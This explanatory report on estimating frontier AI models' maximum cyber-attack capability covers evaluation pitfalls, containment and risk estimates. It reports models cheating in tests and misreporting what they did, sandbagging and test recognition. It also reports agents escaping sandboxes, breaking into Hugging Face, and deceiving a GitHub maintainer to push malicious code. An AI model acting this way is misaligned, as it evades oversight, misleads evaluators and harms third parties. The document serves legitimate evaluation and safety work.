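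Three older models tended to give up. After some early attempts, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or told the user what to do next. As the task went on, they wrote longer messages and issued fewer commands. Several models also failed to use the scaffold properly. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a summary of the study, reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. Each time an agent failed to call a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue, which used up tokens and filled the context. Two other models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the evaluators had set it to high.

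UK AISI did not repair these faults and rerun the tasks, so it could not tell how many more tasks the models would have solved. The rates are also a poor guide to later models, since the two newest models in the study rarely gave up. But refusals still occur, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Cybench showed.

The evaluators found the problems by reading some failed runs by hand, counting messages and tool calls, searching for phrases such as standard refusals, and having another model label individual messages. Labelling 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per question, so labelling all 6,390 would cost at most about £2,100 per question. UK AISI checked only a sample of the labels. It has since released two open-source tools for this kind of review, Inspect Scout and Transect.

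A reviewer who reads randomly chosen transcripts by hand can also get a statistical bound. If 60 randomly chosen failures contain no false ones, then with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of all the failures are false. This bound covers only faults that a reader can recognise.

### How often models cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its rules that gets the agent to its goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, although none was prompted to.

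According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat at least once in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so the differences among OpenAI's three models may be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts fail. Only runs in which cheating produced the answer inflate a score. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor used to measure them misses some cases. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught.

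The common methods of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Asking the model afterwards does not reliably detect any of these. Models did not consistently report what they had done, and called it wrong less than half of the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on the commands an agent ran and what those commands did.

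Broken tasks can cause both false failures and false successes. UK AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for other ways in and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The grader would have recorded an ordinary failure if the attempt had failed unnoticed, but might have recorded a success if it had worked.

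### Three estimates from the same runs

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any other part of the analysis. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks rather than cybersecurity tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

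METR's standard method counts runs with cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those runs gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, at least 24 times the standard estimate. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

The effect is easy to reproduce with one task. Suppose an agent makes n runs, of which g are honest successes and c reach the answer by cheating. The three treatments give success rates of

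g/n, g/(n − c) and (g + c)/n.

If ten runs include two honest successes and five cheats, the success rate is 20% when cheats count as failures, 40% when they are discarded and 70% when they count as successes. If the agent had been unable to cheat, the rate would have been somewhere between 20% and 70%. Discarding the five runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which overestimates the rate if agents cheat mainly when an honest attempt is going badly. In METR's case, discarding runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

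For a lower bound, the evaluator should count cheating runs as failures. This estimate may be well below the model's real skill, because an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The only way to find out is to run the task again with the shortcut closed. Clearer instructions may reduce cheating, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

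### Whether a shortcut counts as capability

There is a good case for counting a route the task's designer didn't intend when real targets would offer the same route, since an attacker doesn't care what the designer had in mind. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router on the Zero Energy range let agents reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines. Real networks contain mistakes of that kind. The case is weak when the route exists only in the test. For example, extracting the flag from the grading program doesn't show whether an agent could break into a company's network, which has no such program.

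An attack on the test can still require real skill, sometimes more than the task itself. The evaluator should then record a failure on the assigned task and separately describe what the agent attacked and how far it got. The evaluator should exclude the run from any score for writing exploits, but consider it when judging whether the model can find unknown flaws.

Task rules complicate this further, because attackers don't obey them. Attackers ordinarily look up public exploits for the software they are attacking, so doing this is realistic even if a task forbids it, but looking up another competitor's solution to the same puzzle is not, because nobody has published a solution for an attacker's real target.

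An agent that solves a task only by recalling a memorised flag has shown no hacking skill. If it recalls how to exploit a published vulnerability and carries out the attack, it could probably do the same to a company that has not installed the fix. The run is therefore evidence that the agent can attack known flaws, but not that it can find new ones. Evaluators can catch a memorised flag by changing it before the test, but they need a new vulnerability to tell whether the agent remembered a method or worked it out.

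### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is harder to find than the other false failures because a model that underperforms convincingly produces the same transcript as a weaker model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the December 2025 UK AISI study described earlier, evaluated ten detection methods. Even after training the models, the detecting team did about as well as chance, which shows that failing to detect sandbagging is weak evidence of its absence. Five models are too few to rank the methods, and the game doesn't show how often ordinary models sandbag because researchers had built in the underperformance.

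A model has to recognise tests to underperform only on them. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who a human operator was, despite countermeasures. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model won't recognise a test, although neither observation is evidence of sandbagging.

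METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so visibly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It added that a future model that appeared to behave much better could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

An evaluator estimating a maximum doesn't need to know why a model underperformed. If training on a few demonstrations raises the score a lot, as it did for one model in the auditing game, the evaluator should use the higher score, whether the model was sandbagging, gave up early or was unfamiliar with the format. If the score doesn't rise, sandbagging is less likely, though the model could also have resisted the training.

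### Why elicitation requires containment

To find a model's maximum capability, evaluators switch off its filters, remove its refusals, give it hacking tools and let it run for a long time. They also encourage persistence. In its 2025 study, UK AISI told agents to be creative and tenacious, which should make them less likely to give up early but may also make them keep looking for a way round the rules. Good elicitation therefore produces an unusually dangerous agent, which the evaluator has to contain. Containment also protects the result, since an agent that gets out may find the answer outside the test environment. Two incidents in July 2026 show how this can go wrong.

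OpenAI ran its agents without the usual guardrails because it intended them to stay in a closed sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that several models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's production systems. They were apparently looking for information that would help them solve or bypass the test. Nobody had planted the flaw, so the breakout is better evidence of offensive skill than many benchmark scores, but it doesn't measure the models' ability to solve the assigned ExploitGym tasks.

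UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and had deliberately given its agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. The agents therefore did not have to escape to reach real systems. Seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

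In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public GitHub project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that coincidental matches led the agent to choose targets unconnected with the test. The episode is therefore good evidence that the agent was persistent, but only weak evidence that it is skilled at deceiving people.

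UK AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders. No system was monitoring the agents' actions in real time. The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm.

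The runs in the incident were also not independent. One agent left messages and account details online, and later agents found and used them. An evaluator who treated those runs as independent would misjudge both the success rate and its uncertainty.

Later investigations looked at whether the model knew that it was attacking real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. In replications, it also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.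 The 83% figure is not the rate to expect in an ordinary test, because the replays started from a point chosen in a run that had already gone wrong. But evaluators can't rely on a model to notice when its actions go beyond the test.

### What changed by October

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation could resume. By then, UK AISI had tightened internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had promised that the redesign would include checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, which should also reduce false failures. It had also scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts, according to iTnews.

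OpenAI's first repairs were not enough. It cut the number of connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some for tasks such as logging and authentication. When it set agents to attack those services, they found flaws in almost all of them, which gave the agents limited internet access. In September, an agent in a training run got out again and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and resumed on 1 October with no live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's testing agents also escaped their virtual machines, through flaws that the company says it has since fixed. Evaluators should test a sandbox with agents at least as capable as those it will hold.

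### What isolation costs in realism

An agent in a closed sandbox cannot download new tools, read the latest documentation or rent outside servers as a real attacker can, so its score may understate what the attacker could achieve. Evaluators can partly make up for this by installing tools in advance and providing a stored copy of useful web pages. OpenAI has built a large collection of this kind and considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation. The gpt-oss study partly supports this view, because browsing did not help that model with cyber tasks, though stronger agents may benefit more from browsing.

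Stored pages can't reproduce the reactions of real people or organisations. To test whether an agent can deceive an employee, for example, the evaluator needs simulated employees or volunteers. Diario TI recommends working in stages, from simulated networks to monitored environments with authorised destinations, and reserving access to outside systems for exceptional cases. This leaves some attacks untested, but it is a sensible compromise because wider access to outside systems would expose people who never agreed to the experiment.

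Isolation also makes scores more accurate in one respect, because agents can't look up solutions or leave messages for later runs. An evaluator can estimate how much isolation lowers scores by running the same tasks with stored pages and then with access to a short list of approved live sites. If scores are higher with live access, the evaluator should review the transcripts to establish whether the agents found useful documentation or the answers.

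The strictest form of isolation, physically separating the computers from the internet, also has practical drawbacks. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that research teams would have to work at data centres around the world and doubts that the added security would justify this. Separation by software is easier, but UK AISI (2026) says that an evaluation environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and OpenAI's experience shows that this is hard to achieve.

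### A reviewer's checklist

- Has somebody solved every task by the intended route, in the same environment and with the same tools?
- How many runs ended in refusal, surrender, a tool error or exhausted context, and do these cluster on particular tasks?
- Did reviewers read a random sample of the failures and every success on which an important claim depends?
- What share of cheating does the automated monitor miss, and how did the evaluators measure that?
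- What is the score with cheating runs counted as failures, and with them counted as successes?
- Could the model have seen the tasks or their solutions in training?
- Did the evaluators train the model on demonstrations before concluding that it lacked the skill?
- Could agents reach the scorer, the internet or anything left over from another run?
- Who was monitoring the runs as they happened, and could they stop them?

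## From measured scores to an estimate of the maximum

Checked runs give the evaluator a lower bound on what the reference attacker could achieve. A developer choosing safeguards also needs a best estimate of the maximum, and some idea of how wrong it could be. This estimate rests on assumptions about untried set-ups. The evaluator can draw those assumptions from four sources.

| Method | What it covers | How it tends to fail |
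|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating over budget | More tokens, attempts or training compute for a set-up already tested | The trend changes, or one hard step stops all progress |
| Adding a margin for untried elicitation | Scaffolds, tools and training that the evaluator did not try | Little evidence shows how large the margin should be |
| Asking experts | Anything, including private data and human operators | Experts share blind spots and are too sure of themselves |
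| Checking against later results | Errors in earlier estimates | The answer comes after the release decision |

### A worked estimate

The methods work best together, as this example with invented numbers shows. A developer plans to publish a model's weights, and the reference attacker is a criminal group. The evaluator's agent gets one attempt of up to 50 million tokens at each of 100 held-out tasks and solves 40. With 95% confidence, its success rate on tasks of this kind is at least 32%.

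The group had a budget of 200 million tokens per task. Each of the last few doublings of the budget raised the score by three percentage points. At that rate, two more doublings would bring it to 46%.

The evaluator can estimate how much untried elicitation methods would add by looking at how much earlier models gained from later methods. Suppose it has retested ten earlier models long after their release, at the original budget but with the best methods known by the time of the retest. Their scores rose by 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 18, 22 and 30 points. Adding the median gain of 10 points gives a central estimate of 56%, and adding the largest gives 76%. If the new model's gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has one chance in eleven of exceeding all ten earlier gains.

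The one-in-eleven figure is probably too low. The record understates the gains, because someone may still find better methods for the old models, and a well-funded attacker may be better at elicitation than the teams that did the retesting. Adding the two gains together is also a simplification. A longer run and a better scaffold may solve some of the same extra tasks, in which case 56% counts those tasks twice. Or the better scaffold may help the agent make good use of a longer run, in which case the sum is too low. Testing each of two scaffolds at two budgets would show whether the gains overlap or reinforce each other.

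Percentage points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale, since a score of 90% cannot rise by 20 points. The evaluator can use the odds instead, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. Doubling the odds raises a score of 40% to 57%, and a score of 90% to 95%. A score of zero stays at zero, so for a model that solved nothing the evaluator has to rely on partial progress or easier tasks.

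### Compute-equivalent gain

Most evaluators don't have a record of ten retested models, so they may look for a general figure. The best-known one comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding, which researchers had tested on different tasks, they used a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

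Let P(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with C₀ to P*, its compute-equivalent gain is

C* / C₀, where P(C*) = P*.

For example, if tools raise a model's score from 20% to 35%, and a plain model would need ten times the training compute to score 35%, the tools are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Most techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. UK AISI quotes this five-to-twentyfold range in its elicitation protocol.

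The range is a good reason not to set the margin at zero, but evaluators shouldn't use it as the margin for a current cyber agent, because it describes gains over plain models from 2023 or earlier. A current agent already has tools, a scaffold and trained reasoning, so its measured score includes much of that gain, and the evaluator needs to know what an attacker could still add.

Converting a cyber result into compute-equivalent gain is also difficult because the answer depends on how much extra training compute raises scores. Merves and colleagues' better-equipped environment raised agents' success rate by 9.5 points. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points to a plain agent's score, the environment is equivalent to about a fourfold increase in compute, or about ninefold if the tenfold increase adds only 10 points. To measure the effect of compute, researchers would need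 several models that differ only in training compute, but successive frontier models also differ in their data and reinforcement learning, and their developers seldom publish the compute used.

Recent gains on cyber tasks also vary widely. In Palisade's second competition, the agent CAI solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code, whereas gpt-oss-120b's score after extra cyber training was within the error bars of its old one. Until a scaling curve has been measured for cyber agents, an evaluator's own retests are a better guide to the margin.

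### The Zero Energy evaluation

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, presents results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike "The Last Ones", has no deliberately planted route to the target. UK AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and also found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

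According to Help Net Security, the defences included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The agent began with network access but no login. UK AISI told it only that its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled but reusable form of the password) of the administrator account for the research machines.

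The lower bounds in the table are one-sided 95% bounds calculated from the counts.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Lower bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but counting it as a failure would lower the bound from 76% to 66%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time is a better guide to what an attacker should expect than the fastest time, which many headlines gave.

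The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little statistical doubt about its performance on this network. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test conditions, which UK AISI discloses in unusual detail.

| Condition | Effect on an estimate of what an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| A misconfigured router let agents reach internal services without first breaking in from outside | Too high for an attacker who starts outside; about right for one who already has a foothold |
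| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Too high for networks that use it |
| The latest security patches dated from before September 2026 | Too high for promptly patched networks, if the agents used flaws that later patches fix |
| No security team watched the network or responded | Too high for a monitored network |
| The goal was one password hash | Too high for a whole operation, which also has to steal data or cause disruption |
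| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Either: a large network takes longer to search, but users and old systems give an attacker more openings |
| UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Too high for an ordinary account; right for an attacker who can get round them |
| UK AISI's scaffold and budget left room for improvement | Too low |
| No person steered the agent | Too low for a skilled team |
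| The agents had no internet access | Too low, although it also kept them from looking up answers |

Some of these conditions depend on the reference attacker, most clearly the router error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that UK AISI acknowledges the error put the models in a position of "assumed compromise". This is a realistic starting point for a state service that can get into a network by other means, but for a novice it skips a step that might have been the hardest. UK AISI plans to fix the error and test the models from both inside and outside the network. The difference between the two scores will show how much the error mattered.

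The safeguards matter most for attackers who use the public service. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures do not measure how many complete attacks would get past the safeguards. A complete attack would need the model to keep cooperating for many hours without a filter or monitor intervening, so the rate for Astra could be far below the 8.5% of requests it did not refuse. But a single reliable way round the safeguards would make the rate much higher.

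### "A floor, not a ceiling"

UK AISI calls its findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. UK AISI says better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human operator might improve the results. It also suspects that the models can do more than the test revealed, because they did original, experimental security research that it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

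The description is accurate if an attacker has the models without safeguards. Better elicitation could make attacks on this network faster and cheaper, but it could not raise the score, which is already 12 out of 12. Its effect would appear mainly on harder networks. Because every run succeeded, Zero Energy cannot show how much harder a network would have to be before GPT-6.2 Astra failed.

Attacks on live companies could succeed much less often than 78% of the time, for example when the attacker starts outside a monitored, fully patched network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that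 the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. UK AISI did not test that claim, which is a judgement by people who see many such networks.

### How well experts predicted the result

Engadget reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, UK AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, and progress still exceeded them. These forecasts were all too low, which suggests that evaluators should adjust their experts' estimates upwards.

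The forecasters' error is partly excusable because they were predicting how long a network without the router error would withstand attack, and the models faced an easier one. Until UK AISI runs the corrected version, nobody can say how much of the surprise was due to the models rather than the router error.

Experts did better on the Hugging Face break-in, which used at least three unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* argues that expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already given good reason to expect models without safeguards to be capable of such an attack. The argument is plausible, though it is easier to find the right warnings after the event. To learn whether its experts are reliable, an evaluator must record their estimates in advance. Each expert should give a range privately, before any discussion, and the evaluator should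 later count how many ranges contained the result. If only half of the 90% ranges did, they were far too narrow.

Later models are only an indirect check on how well an earlier model was elicited. GPT-6 Astra's success does not show that UK AISI failed to bring out what Sol could do, since Astra may be more capable. Retesting Sol with a newer scaffold would measure the earlier elicitation gap directly. The evaluator could also give Sol the outline of a route that Astra found. If Sol then completed the attack, it had the practical skill but could not find the route, which an expert operator might have supplied.

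### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI based its decision of 1 September on automated benchmarks, both public and private, and on tests led by experts.

The automated tests included the internal set of 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found two zero-days that were not part of the test and used them in an exploit. Astra also performed much better than Sol in Irregular's independent tests.

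The experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This kind of evidence avoids most of the difficulties of estimating a maximum. OpenAI needed no margin or extrapolation because the exploits worked against real, well-defended software and demonstrated skill already close to what the threshold describes.

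The reported results fit the definition closely but not exactly. The first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and does not explain in its announcement how much the experts guided the model. It also paraphrases the condition there as working "without a person guiding each step", which would permit occasional help. Given the harm that could come from underestimating such a model, OpenAI was right not to wait for more examples.

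Zero Energy later provided evidence for the other condition, which concerns novel attacks on hardened targets given a high-level goal. UK AISI's researchers thought the findings supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The router error slightly weakens that support because the attacks did not have to begin from outside.

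### What tests of autonomous agents leave out

A skilled team can always let the model work on its own, so in principle it can do at least as well as an autonomous agent. The autonomous score is therefore a lower bound for the team too. Expert uplift is the difference between what experts achieve with the model and without it. UK AISI did not measure this uplift on Zero Energy.

Even modest help from a human operator could make an agent much more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent gets each of ten dependent steps right 90% of the time. If an operator notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of completing all ten steps rises from about 35% to about 60%.

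Measuring uplift properly takes three groups of attempts: by experts alone, by the model alone, and by experts with the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts succeed in 30% of attempts and the model in 40%. If their failures were independent, at least one of them would succeed in

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%

of cases. A joint score above 58% would suggest that cooperation adds something beyond having two chances. A joint score below 40% would mean that the experts were getting in the model's way. Such trials are expensive. On "The Last Ones", 30 attempts without a model would use some 600 hours of expert time.

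Attackers can use private tools for the steps that are hardest for a model. A state service with an unpublished exploit might use it to enter a network and leave the rest to an agent. Evaluators can imitate this without secret exploits by giving the agent a foothold or a stolen login at the start. They should report the score for each starting position separately, since an average across them would not represent any real attacker.

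Defenders work in the other direction, and they make speed important. Suppose a security team has a constant 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that lasts t hours then finishes unnoticed with probability

0.95^t.

If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of detecting and stopping an attack, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 45% chance of finishing in its median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, would have about an 11% chance. The two models have indistinguishable success rates on Zero Energy, but the faster one would be about four times as likely to finish against these defenders. The 5% is invented, and a faster agent might also be easier to detect. Diario TI reports Haigh's view that attacks like these would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. Evaluators could measure the detection rate instead of assuming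 it if they used a range with a working security team.

### How quickly an estimate expires

The length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete has been growing at an increasing rate. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the doubling time at roughly eight months (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

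| Doubling time | Growth in task length after six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

The trend is across successive models, so it does not imply that any one model's maximum doubles every few months. An estimate for a single model goes out of date only as people find better ways to use it or as it becomes cheaper to run. An estimate of what attackers can do with any available model goes out of date much faster, because they can switch to a new one. The two Astra models came out little more than two months apart, and the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 60% from the first to the second.

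Attackers without access to closed models have to wait for open-weight models to reach the same capability. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027, assuming they continue to lag the frontier by about as much as they do now. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found in a preliminary assessment that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

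The trend can also substitute for compute-equivalent gain, and using it requires no information about training compute. When UK AISI raised its token limit, its estimate rose from about two hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The conversion is rough because the 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, but it shows that a restrictive test can make a current model look about a year old.

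An evaluator should put an expiry date on each estimate. One doubling time, now about five months, is a sensible limit for an estimate of what attackers can do with any available model. For a single model, the evaluator should retest when someone publishes a much better scaffold, when the price falls sharply or when the weights become public, rather than on a fixed date.

### Converting capability into harm

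A government or an insurer may want an estimate in money or lives. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models that convert benchmark scores into such estimates. Each model divides a type of attack into steps and asks how AI changes four factors. In simplified form,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

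Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI lets each group make 30 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $240 million a year. Separating the factors lets defenders see whether more attacks or a higher success rate accounts for the increase.

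The weakest step is going from a benchmark score to the four factors. In the study, human experts, and language models playing experts, estimate what a given score on the benchmarks Cybench or BountyBench implies for each factor. A simulation then combines their answers by drawing thousands of values from the ranges they gave. This carries their stated uncertainty through to the result, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share. In the example, if the true success rate with AI could be anything from 6% to 20%, the expected harm ranges from $180 million to $600 million, even if the other factors are known exactly.

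Harm predicted from Cybench scores would barely change for a much stronger model, because GPT-5.5 already succeeds in about 94% of attempts at the benchmark's tasks. The score used as input is also only a lower bound, measured with one set-up. An analyst should instead enter a range for the reference attacker's maximum, even though this widens the final estimate.

Records of real attacks could help correct the experts' estimates. The Straits Times mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But estimating the four factors requires knowing what the attackers could have done without AI, and knowing that an attack was AI-assisted does not establish this. For now, these models are more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting losses.

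### A model reporting statement

A published estimate should show what the evaluators measured and what they assumed. For the invented model that solved 40 of 100 tasks, the statement could read as follows.

> We tested the release version of the model on 1 March 2027, with its trained refusals removed and its misuse filters off. The reference attacker is a criminal group that holds the weights and has $1 million, ten security professionals and several months. Our agent solved 40 of 100 held-out tasks, with one attempt of up to 50 million tokens at each. We read all 100 transcripts and counted runs that reached the answer by cheating as failures. With 95% confidence, the agent's success rate on such tasks is at least 32%. We estimate that an agent built by this attacker could reach 56%, and we put the chance that it could exceed 76% at about one in ten. Both figures are extrapolations. They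 assume that the score rises by three points each time the token budget doubles, up to 200 million tokens, and that methods we have not tried would add about as much as they later added to ten earlier models (2 to 30 points, median 10). The estimate covers an agent working alone, and help from the group's own experts or private exploits could raise it. The test network had no active defenders, so success against a monitored company would probably be less frequent. We would consider a success rate of 50% dangerous, so our evidence does not support a claim that the model is unable to do serious harm. We will retest the model by 1 August 2027, or sooner if another team reports a score above 56%.
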